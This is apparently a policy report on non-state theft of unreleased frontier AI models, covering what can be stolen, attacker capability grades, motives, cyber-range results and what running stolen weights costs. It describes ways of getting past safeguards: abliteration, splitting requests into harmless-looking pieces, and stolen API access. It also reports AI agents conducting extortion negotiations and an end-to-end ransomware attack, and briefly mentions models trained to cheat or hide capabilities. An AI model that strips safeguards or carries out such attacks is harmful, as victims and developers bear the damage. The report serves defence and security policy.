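# Theft of unreleased frontier AI models by non-state actors: motives, attribution and defences

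## What is a pre-release frontier model, and what about it can be stolen?

A pre-release frontier model is an AI model that equals or surpasses the best publicly available model but that its developer has not released. The developer may still be training it, testing it or using it in-house. It may also have shared the model with a few vetted partners, or finished it and set it aside. Most such models are large language models, which produce text and code and can increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

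Training produces a very large file containing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and encode what the model can do. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and five colleagues for the American research institute RAND, put the size of frontier models in the terabytes. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone with a full copy of the weights and the code to run them can use the model without its developer.

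Governments and many non-state actors have obvious reasons to want such a file. Non-state actors are people whom no government directs, including criminal groups, hobbyists, employees acting alone and private firms. An attacker is state-linked if it works for a government, or if a government directs, pays or knowingly shelters it. A thief can also profit without copying the file, by using the model on its owner's servers, learning how its builders made it, or collecting its answers and training an imitation on them. Which of these a thief can do depends a good deal on how close the model is to release, because the group of people with access to it changes at every stage.

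### From training to release, or to the shelf

During training, a developer saves copies of the weights at intervals. These copies are called checkpoints, and a late one is a usable model, so a developer usually has more than one file to guard. Anthropic describes this practice in its April 2026 system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. At this stage, the people with the closest access to the weights are the staff who run the training and, if the developer rents its computers, the cloud host's staff. RAND's most basic benchmark relies on the cloud providers' data centres for physical protection.

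Contractors also work with models before release. Anthropic uses crowd workers from data-work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. These workers need to see a model's answers but don't need access to its weights.

The company then puts the model to work. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer, calls this internal deployment and defines it as the deployment of AI systems within the companies that develop them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses a narrower definition, models that conduct privileged tasks inside a laboratory, and says they are increasingly used for AI engineering and research. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it let staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, because it was worried the model might damage internal systems. It opened that version to staff on 24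 February 2026, more than a month before it published the system card. In that time, access widened from a training team to much of the company. Outsiders can hardly tell how many people have such access. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that outsiders can see little of how companies use their most capable models internally.

Safety testers are the first outsiders to get real access to an unreleased model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, to test it for risks such as cyberattack and loss of control. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a study described in its *Progress Report* (2026). What a thief could take from a tester depends on the technical form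 of this access. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint through an API, which lets a user send text to the owner's servers and receive text back. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and held credentials for the model but no copy of it, so someone who broke into METR could have stolen access to the model but not its weights.

Developers also give selected partners access to models that are not generally available, through restricted-access programmes. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity only. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026. It said in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that it did so at the request of the US government and planned general release within weeks. What a thief could steal from a partner is again mostly credentials. The exception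 is on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines and so holds the weights. RAND lists this as one of five environments where models need protection, along with training, research, internal use and the public API.

After general release, anyone can buy access to the model, so a stolen login is worth roughly what it saves its user in fees and identity checks. The weights and the knowledge of how the company made them remain secret. Guarding the developer's own copies of the weights becomes pointless only if it publishes them. If the developer shelves the model instead, partners lose access, but the weights stay as valuable as they were, and someone can steal them for as long as the developer keeps any copy, including old snapshots.

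### Versions with the safeguards off

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and account monitoring that limit harmful use of a model. Testers who want to know the worst a model could do have to get past them, because a model that refuses to write an exploit gives no evidence about whether it could. Laboratories therefore keep versions without safeguards. Anthropic used one such version of Mythos Preview, called "helpful only", in some of its risk evaluations. METR received the ordinary checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, another that OpenAI called "railfree", and access to the model's raw chain of thought, which is the working notes it writes before it answers.

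How much such a version is worth depends on what the thief wants it for. OpenAI describes layered protections around GPT-5.6, starting with training the models to be safe. For the larger models, classifiers also monitor activity inside the network while it generates an answer, and can stop the generation. OpenAI scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe outputs in real time, and automated systems check for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Only the safety training is in the weights. The other protections are part of the service around the model, so a thief who copies the weights file does not get them.

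Stolen weights retain the model's refusal training, but a thief can remove it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes "abliteration", a way of removing a model's safety constraints, and quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who calls safeguards on models that people run themselves "effectively meaningless". Stealing a helpful-only snapshot therefore saves a weight thief the step of removing the safeguards. Access to that snapshot is far more useful to someone who steals a login, because they can't alter the model themselves and no customer can buy the unguarded version.

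Products and weights do not always match one to one. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a single new model.

### What a thief can take

| Object of theft | What the thief can then do | Can the owner revoke it? | Would the owner notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run and alter the model at will, without filters or monitoring | No | Perhaps during the copying, which moves terabytes; hardly at all afterwards |
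| Access | Use the model as its owner serves it, within the limits of the stolen account | Yes, by cancelling the credential | Often, from bills and logs, if somebody reads them |
| Algorithmic insights | Build better models, or sell the knowledge to someone who can | No | Seldom; a conversation leaves no log |
| Outputs for distillation | Train an imitation with part of the ability | Further collection, yes; answers already collected, no | Perhaps, from the volume and pattern of questions |

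**Weights.** A thief who takes the weights avoids nearly all the expense of making the model. According to RAND (2024), the thief still needs the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and computing power to run the model. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND estimated the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), but that estimate is two years old and assumes efficient hardware. A file of several terabytes is no use on a laptop, so many hobbyists couldn't run the model without renting machines. If a stolen model runs on a commercial host, the owner can ask the host to take it down, though this leaves copies elsewhere untouched. The US telecommunications agency NTIA observes that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, and that this affects how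 well takedown requests work.

A thief can steal **access** to a model while the owner keeps the model and pays for the thief's use. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security firm Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them reconnaissance, attempts with stolen keys and searches for exposed configuration files. Symantec calls the theft of model access LLMjacking. It lets thieves stay anonymous and avoid bans on their own accounts. The article doesn't discuss unreleased models specifically, and most of the traffic looks indiscriminate. But the targets include hastily set up internal test systems, which are a natural place for an unreleased model.

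**Algorithmic insights.** *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They can apply to training a model, adjusting it afterwards with less computing power, or running the finished model. They are very valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. They also leak easily. Some fit into a few sentences or lines of code, and an employee can accidentally reveal one at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism behind today's language models is among the most valuable insights, but it is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone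 call.

Stolen weights give a thief one model that is ready to use, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. But building models takes computing power, data and good engineers, so a criminal without these would have to find a buyer who has them. An insight can also lose its value within weeks if another laboratory discovers the same thing.

Distillation copies part of a model's ability by training another model on its outputs. It takes a great many outputs, so distilling an unreleased model requires either stealing access or abusing legitimate access. In 2024, RAND's experts gave amateurs and lone professionals at most a 20 per cent chance of succeeding at distillation, and crime syndicates and insiders 20 to 40 per cent, but warned that the method could change very fast. Distillation may be getting cheaper. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper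 Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported a flaw in an OpenAI process that let researchers move a model's reasoning traces into other models.

### How capable the thieves are

Nevo and his colleagues at RAND sorted attackers into five grades of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), based on what they can bring to a single operation. Five security levels (SL1 to SL5) correspond to these grades. The sizes in the table are upper bounds. The grades' names are only illustrative, and their definitions take precedence.

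| Operational capacity | The operation is at most roughly comparable to | RAND's examples | Security level that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security, several days, $1,000; no existing infrastructure or access | Many hobbyist hackers; more experienced ones attacking entirely at random | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
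| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000; personal cyber infrastructure, no existing access | Many individual professionals; capable groups in untargeted or low-priority attacks | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; major attack infrastructure, no existing access. Also insiders, with far less money and skill but significant access | World-renowned criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial espionage organisations | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
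| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million; vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies; the top nations can each run over 100 such operations a year | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
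| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, $1 billion; state infrastructure and access built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states value most | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

The assurances in the last column weaken towards the bottom, and none amounts to certainty. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report.

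Hobbyists fall into OC1 almost by definition. They can realistically aim for access, through a key left in public code or a test server without a password. RAND's experts estimated that an OC1 operation would have a 40 to 60 per cent chance of exploiting exposed credentials at an average technology company with only ordinary defences. That estimate covers only one useful step towards stealing the weights.

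People who sell stolen accounts collect keys and passwords in bulk, wherever they find them, and often sell them without knowing what they open. Most of these sellers rank at OC1 or OC2, because untargeted attacks are low on the scale even when the attacker is skilled. A seller could still get a partner's login to an unreleased model by luck.

Extortion and ransomware groups steal data or lock it, then demand money. RAND grades operations rather than organisations, so the most capable of these groups count as OC3 when they choose a victim and pursue it for months, but as OC2 when they send out a thousand identical emails. The experts put the chance that bribing or blackmailing an employee will succeed at no more than 20 per cent for OC2 and at 60 to 80 per cent for OC3.

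RAND puts insiders in the same grade as criminal gangs because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap. An unhappy researcher has no botnet and may not know how to break into a building, but already has the access that a gang would spend months trying to get. SL2 does not cover insiders at all, and RAND names them as one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Insiders are also best placed to take algorithmic insights, some of which they know from memory.

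The capability of hired hackers depends on the client's budget, ranging from a single professional at OC2 to an espionage firm at OC3. If the client is a government, they are state-linked. Commercial rivals, the last group, fit RAND's heading of industrial espionage and so belong at OC3, whether they hire intruders or recruit a competitor's engineer. Unlike a ransomware gang, which would have to look for a buyer, a rival may well have the computers and staff needed to use stolen algorithmic insights or carry out distillation.

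Most non-state actors therefore fall between OC1 and OC3. A large company could easily spend $10 million on a break-in, but it could not readily obtain the legal cover or the power to intercept a country's communications that help define OC4. The boundaries between the lower levels look less reliable, because RAND drew them in 2024 in terms of people, weeks and dollars, and AI is changing what a person can do in a week. Symantec observed operators who had instructed a stolen model to look for targets, break in and steal credentials for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. The Symantec researchers did not consider the individual techniques new, but combining them in one self-directed agent lowers the skill that a broad campaign requires. An attacker with an OC1 budget may now be capable of some of what RAND expected from OC2.

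## Why would an attacker want a model before its release?

Attackers can get help from a model without stealing one. Open models, whose developers publish the weights, are free to download, and anyone can pay to use closed models, which run only on their developers' servers. Stealing an unreleased model is harder, so it makes sense only if the thief gets something these models don't offer. That could be a capability nobody else has, or a version with fewer safeguards than customers get. It could also be a chance to attack software before its makers have fixed the flaws the model can find, or a share in discoveries the developer has made with the model but not published.

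### What the thief could gain

A new capability is most useful to an attacker while the victims don't have it. A company with access to the same model can use it to find and fix weaknesses in its own network before an attacker exploits them. Before release, only the developer, its testers and its partners can do this. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, argues that AI companies should protect their internal models first, because the most capable and dangerous models are probably internal.

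The same essay lists several kinds of internal model with weakened safeguards, some of which would be much more useful to a thief than others. Helpful-only models and models tuned for security work are obvious targets. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Cyber extra hacking ability and fewer restrictions, and offers it only to vetted defenders. GPT-5.5 Cyber, which followed three weeks later, is mainly more permissive than the ordinary GPT-5.5, and OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable.

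Companies also train some models on dangerous material, such as biological data, to find out how much harm a malicious user could do with a model after release. Someone who stole one of these models would benefit from training that they might not have the data or skill to do themselves. "Model organisms" are less useful to a thief because researchers train them to misbehave, for example by cheating at tasks or hiding what they can do. Companies may never evaluate the capabilities of some internal variants, so they might not know how dangerous a stolen one was.

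An attacker could also use an unreleased model to find software vulnerabilities before they are patched. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported that Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Mozilla used the preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Until Mozilla shipped those patches, anyone else with the model could have looked for the same flaws and exploited them. A thief would not need long, since *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a confirmed exploit at 10 hours in 2026, down from 9.7 months in 2022.

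Developers can reduce this advantage by giving defenders a head start, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme for Mythos Preview. The head start works best for software that updates itself, such as a browser. A factory controller that nobody has updated for ten years stays vulnerable whether or not its manufacturer had early access. The thief can still exploit it after the model goes on sale, but will then be competing with other attackers who can buy the model.

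An unpublished discovery is a result rather than an ability, such as a list of flaws that nobody has reported yet or a mathematical shortcut against an encryption method. Like an algorithmic insight, it can fit in a document, so a thief might get it by reading the right person's messages, without stealing the model. Someone who steals only the model might not get the discovery, because they would have to think of the right question and might have to pay for a lot of computing power to answer it.

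### How quickly the lead runs out

A stolen model's lead in capability shrinks from the moment of the theft, because other developers keep working. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. It also found that the leading model on its capabilities index stays at the top for a median of about seven weeks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the hacking skills of frontier models since 2023, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

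These lags run from one public release to another. Someone who steals a model before its release can also use it in the weeks until release. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief copies the weights 13 weeks before the developer releases the model, and that an equally good open model appears 17 weeks after the release. The capability is then scarce for 13 + 17 = 30 weeks, but the thief's advantage over others changes at release.

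| Weeks after the theft (illustrative) | Who else can use an equally good model | What the thief has that they lack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 13 | The developer's staff, testers and chosen partners | Most people lack the capability altogether |
| 13 to 30 | Any paying customer, on the developer's servers | A copy without filters or monitoring |
| After 30 | Anyone with the hardware to run an open model | Little, apart from any discoveries that are still secret |

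Once a model is released, anyone can buy access to it, so the advantage of having a stolen copy is mainly that it lacks safeguards. That may still be very valuable to someone whose requests the public version would refuse. A stolen login is less useful than a stolen copy because the advantage it gives lasts at most 13 weeks.

The total is sensitive to the lag. With AISI's upper figure of seven months, or about 30 weeks, the capability would be scarce for 43 weeks. With the lags that AISI measured in 2025, it would have been scarce for roughly 39 to 56 weeks, so open models have since shortened the period of scarcity for the same theft by about two or three months.

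The theft itself could shorten the thieves' usable time further, since RAND allows several months for an operation by a crime syndicate, and the thieves then need hardware and time to get the model running. Competition between the closed developers could shorten it too. If the top model typically keeps its lead for seven weeks, the lead could change hands once or twice in the 13 weeks before release, and another company's customers might have a better model before the stolen one is released. But a model that overtakes another on an overall index isn't necessarily better at hacking.

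A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind is one to nearly two doublings behind. Tests of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also suggest a large gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by AISI and its American counterpart, found it significantly below the most recent frontier models. It was still better than GLM-5.2, one of the models behind AISI's estimate of the lag, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A thief may therefore have a large advantage for a short time, especially in writing exploits, the programs that use software flaws to break into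 systems.

If a developer shelves a model instead of releasing it, its capability stays scarce until another developer builds a model as good, and outsiders can't tell when that will be. Imitators can't train on its answers either, because the public never gets to use it. Some of the reasons for shelving a model, such as doubts about whether it can be kept under control, could also make it more attractive to someone who wants to do damage. Those doubts should also worry the thief, who would be running the model without the developer's controls.

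### What the capability tests found

The best public evidence comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a corporate network and takes 32 steps from first entry to full takeover. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The model also solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles.

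Mythos Preview had a much smaller lead on easier puzzles. It solved more than 85 per cent of the "apprentice" tasks, but UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 scored similarly. Its advantage was in long chains of actions, where a model must use what it learned at one step in the next. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* likewise describes continued improvement on the puzzles and significant improvement on the simulated attacks. An attacker who needed only one script would have gained little from stealing the model that month.

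Attackers can try again after a failure. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds three times in ten would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five attempts. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert somebody. AISI's simulation had no active defenders or security monitoring, so it did not measure that risk. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks.

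A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. According to an AISI post quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would do at least that much better by chance nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, because no model, including the earlier Mythos Preview, had ever finished that range, which simulates an industrial control system. This matters for anyone guarding checkpoints, because two snapshots of one model, tested a month apart, had different abilities.

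By then Anthropic was no longer the only company with this capability, though it had announced Mythos Preview only in April. AISI's chart, reproduced in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, shows that GPT-5.5 Cyber also reached full network takeover in its best attempts. OpenAI restricted its model to vetted users too, so the capability was still not on general sale, but a thief could have stolen it from either company. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* presents AISI's comparison as a sign that similar abilities may be emerging across the best models as they improve at long tasks, reasoning and coding. AISI is now building harder ranges with active defences, which should give a better idea of what a stolen model could do to a company that is watching its network.

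OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, rated GPT-6 Astra higher still. It was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the grade above High in its Preparedness Framework. A developer's rating of its own product is weaker evidence than an outside test, but this rating has consequences that OpenAI would have no commercial reason to want. The framework requires extra safety and security controls for a Critical model during development, so OpenAI accepts that such a model is dangerous to lose even if it is never released.

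### Secret discoveries and the NSA's warning

The evidence for unpublished discoveries is more recent and much vaguer. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect the government's classified and military networks, said that frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. It called the threat significant and told the operators of those networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) also quotes a joint statement by the NSA and two other federal offices that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

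The government has not identified the discoveries or the companies. Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic said the method does not break the standards in practice, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, not Anthropic's, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The NSA's guidance supports the official's account, as it still recommends ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

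AI companies therefore seem to hold unpublished results that the US government thinks are worth acting on. How much those results would help a thief is unknown. The NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, but did not say that anyone had broken them.

CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that thieves might also steal any code-breaking methods that the laboratories find. It quotes Philip Reiner, head of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, who wants AI companies to secure their models "like the national security assets they've become". udn's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese summary of a Financial Times report, credits the NSA itself with a warning that rival states could steal the discoveries and decrypt Western data. Neither Otto nor Matishak and Martin quote the NSA giving that warning, so it may be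 a journalist's inference.

A method for breaking encryption would be most useful to somebody who already has encrypted data to read. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting such data now to decrypt later. Intelligence services can intercept traffic on a large scale and store it for years, but few criminal groups can. A way to forge digital signatures would be more useful to criminals. The methods on the NSA's list include some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. A group that could forge those signatures could disguise malware as a genuine update, or spend other people's coins, without an archive of old messages. The government has published nothing to suggest that anyone can do this yet.

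A discovery like this could keep its value far longer than the 30 weeks in the example above. Encryption is slow to replace, and some of the equipment that uses it can't be updated. An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2031 to change how they create digital signatures. A thief with a working attack would have years to use it, unless the attack was published and everyone hurried to replace the encryption.

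### Why many attackers don't need it

Much AI-assisted crime doesn't require an unreleased model. Arutz Sheva's *כך ניסו האקרים רוסים לסחוט חצי מיליון דולר מחברה ישראלית* describes Russian hackers who took about half a million files from a large Israeli company and handed much of the extortion to an AI agent. The agent read the accounts, estimated that the company could pay about $500,000 and helped to write the demand. When the company replied that such attacks usually cost $60,000 to $80,000, the agent treated the reply as an opening to negotiate and suggested presenting the payment as a kind of insurance. Released models can already read accounts and draft letters. An unreleased one might have negotiated a little better, but hardly well enough to justify breaking into an AI company first.

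More technical attacks have also relied on models that anyone can get. The hackers behind the Cairn intrusions used open models, and an earlier campaign used Anthropic's public coding tool. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), Jason Van der Schyff of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argued that the attackers in the earlier campaign had not needed an unusually powerful model, and credited their skill at getting past the safeguards. The attackers appear to have split the work into small requests that each looked harmless. This weakens the case for stealing a model to escape its safeguards, at least for attackers who can do the same.

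Attackers can also use open models such as Kimi K3, which helped testers with exploit development and offensive operations without refusing. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that open models are much cheaper to run than closed ones. Criminals who prefer a closed model can buy stolen access to one. One underground service charges about $60 a month for what it claims are the most advanced models, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Its subscribers evidently find these released models good enough.

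This evidence shows that attackers can do a great deal with the models they already have. They might do more with better ones, but hardly any of them have had the chance to try. The April tests suggest that better models could help with longer tasks, since models that were nearly equal on short tasks diverged over 32 steps. Criminals who now break a job into pieces and direct each piece themselves could hand over the whole job to a stolen model, if it worked as well on a real network as on AISI's simulated one.

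### Whether the warnings create the target

Developers' public warnings can also attract thieves to an unreleased model. Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "fear-based marketing". Even if the warnings were exaggerated and the model was less useful than thieves expected, they could still interest hobbyists who had never thought about unreleased models.

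Later events give this argument some support. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, who relays a Bloomberg report, a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They kept using it, but not for cyberattacks, so they may well have been drawn by the model's fame rather than its hacking ability. The announcement did not give them a way in, however. For that they needed one member's job at an Anthropic contractor and information that other hackers had taken from an AI training company, which the group used to guess the model's location.

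Keeping quiet about the model might not have helped much either. A misconfigured website had already revealed its existence in March, before Anthropic meant to announce it. Once about 40 companies had access, probably with thousands of employees between them, the news would have spread anyway. Defenders also need some warning to repair their systems before a capability spreads. Open models are now only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so a developer that kept quiet until release would use up part of the time everyone else has to prepare.

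The NSA's statement offers a possible compromise. The agency told defenders what to replace but withheld the companies' names and what they had found, so a thief could learn that someone had a secret worth stealing, but not who. Developers can't copy this entirely, because a company that announces a model has to name itself. They could still publish a warning and the repairs it calls for without saying exactly what the model did. This would mostly keep away people who learn about a target from the news. It would make little difference to attackers who already watch the AI companies closely, including foreign intelligence services and well-informed rivals.

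### Who could do more with it

Commercial rivals would probably want an unreleased model to study or imitate it, and its results on hacking tests matter little to them. But if the best model on Epoch AI's index typically keeps its place for seven weeks, a rival that needs six months to turn a stolen model into a product will have copied an outdated model.

For sellers of stolen accounts, a better model is a better label on the product. It doesn't change what they can do themselves.

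Hobbyists start with less skill, so the same model could help them more. David Lindner, the security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that AI most helps people with some technical background who used to get stuck or take too long. A model that can finish 32 steps alone could take such a person from initial access to control of a weakly defended network. But open models already help with much of that work, and a hobbyist could realistically hope to get only stolen access to the model, not its weights.

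Extortion groups already break into weakly defended networks, so an unreleased model would mainly let them attack more networks at once with fewer people directing the work. That would put small companies at greater risk. The group's advantage would last only until an open model caught up and every other group could do the same. AISI's tests don't yet show whether the model would let them into well-defended companies.

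Hired hackers, and the few criminal groups patient enough to spend months on one victim, have the most to gain from an unreleased model. They choose targets that have already fixed the known flaws, so they need flaws that nobody else has found. Mythos Preview found bugs in OpenBSD and Firefox, which are real software with careful maintainers, and this is better evidence that a model can find such flaws than tests on a simulated network without defenders. Kimi K3's results suggest that open models are still well behind at turning such flaws into exploits. A few months with an unreleased model could let these attackers into targets they otherwise couldn't breach, and one break-in at the right company could pay for the theft.

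## What could a criminal group gain from a stolen model or stolen access?

A criminal group could use a stolen model in its own crimes, sell access to it, sell the weights, extort the developer, or publish the weights to build a reputation. Criminals already use and resell stolen access to released models, so there is good evidence about how that trade works. The nearest precedents for selling weights, extorting the developer and publishing weights involve other technology, mainly the designs of Nvidia, whose chips run most large AI models.

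| Way to profit | Who pays | Skills needed after the theft | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the model in crime | Victims of ransomware, fraud or theft | Ordinary criminal skills; with stolen weights, also the engineering to run a large model | Cheaper released models do the job well enough, or the owner cuts off the access |
| Selling access | Users who want a discount, anonymity or a model they can't buy legally | Testing accounts, routing customers' requests, taking payments | The customers' traffic alerts the owner, who cancels the account |
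| Selling the weights | A rival developer, a criminal reseller or a government | Finding a buyer and proving that the file is genuine | Few buyers can use the file and would risk it, and its value falls every month |
| Extorting the developer | The developer | Proving the theft, negotiating, laundering the ransom | The developer doesn't believe the claim, or doesn't trust the group to delete its copy |
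| Publishing for reputation | Nobody directly; later partners may bring in money | Very few | The group attracts the police and gives away what it could have sold |

### Using the model in crime

Ransomware groups already use AI, so they could quickly start using a better model. In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it called the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. According to Slashdot's *AI Agent Executes 'First' End-To-End Ransomware Attack*, the agent got in through an exposed server, stole credentials, took over a live database and destroyed data. Destroying the data may have been a mistake, since victims have little reason to pay for files that no longer exist.

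Technical skill may also be a poorer guide to how dangerous an attacker is than it used to be. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, used a year of Anthropic's investigations into AI-assisted attacks to question the assumption that an attacker's sophistication shows how much risk they pose.

Many ransomware groups rent their software to partners, known as affiliates, who carry out the attacks. The Gentlemen, one of the most active of these groups, relies on AI to develop its tools and lets affiliates keep 90 per cent of each ransom, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia faces extortion threat as hackers set 10-day "timer" for data release* (2026). If such a group stole a model's weights and lent the model to its affiliates on the same terms, it would receive a tenth of the extra income and probably pay all the running costs.

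### What running stolen weights takes

Closed laboratories don't publish the sizes of their models, but the French developer Mistral says its Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model that size take up about 1,050 GB. Nvidia's H200 accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models, have 141 GB of memory each and usually come in servers of eight. One server has 1,128 GB, so the weights leave only 78 GB for the text that the model is processing, which is tight for long tasks or several users at once. Two servers leave about 1,200 GB.

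At an assumed $3 per accelerator-hour, sixteen accelerators cost 16 × 24 × $3 = $1,152 a day. Most advertised prices are higher. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) compares several providers' prices in July 2026, though Hyperbolic is one of those providers and lists itself as the cheapest.

| Provider | Price per H200-hour | Sixteen H200s for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | $3.00 | $1,152 |
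| Hyperbolic | $3.49 | $1,340 |
| RunPod | about $4.39 | $1,686 |
| CoreWeave | about $6.31 | $2,423 |
| AWS, upper end | about $6.87 | $2,638 |

Prices have probably risen since July. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that the venture capital firm a16z found H200 rents had risen 143 per cent since January, and mentions further rises in October. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the increase at 160 per cent. The rental price of the B200, a newer chip, provides a cautious upper figure. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put it at $9.52 an hour in late November. Sixteen accelerators at that price would cost about $3,660 a day.

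Some customers pay less than the advertised price. For the older H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $3.53, compared with the $2.74 customers paid. Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* describes a Chinese company seeking H200 servers for 134,000 yuan a month, apparently per server. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is a little over $3 an hour for each accelerator, so the assumed price is plausible in some markets.

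Whether hardware is a barrier depends on the thief's budget. RAND allows an OC2 operation $10,000, which would pay for four to seven days of hardware at July's prices. An OC3 operation has up to $1 million. It could run the model for all 30 weeks of scarcity in the earlier example for about $280,000 to $550,000, if it had not already spent the money on the theft.

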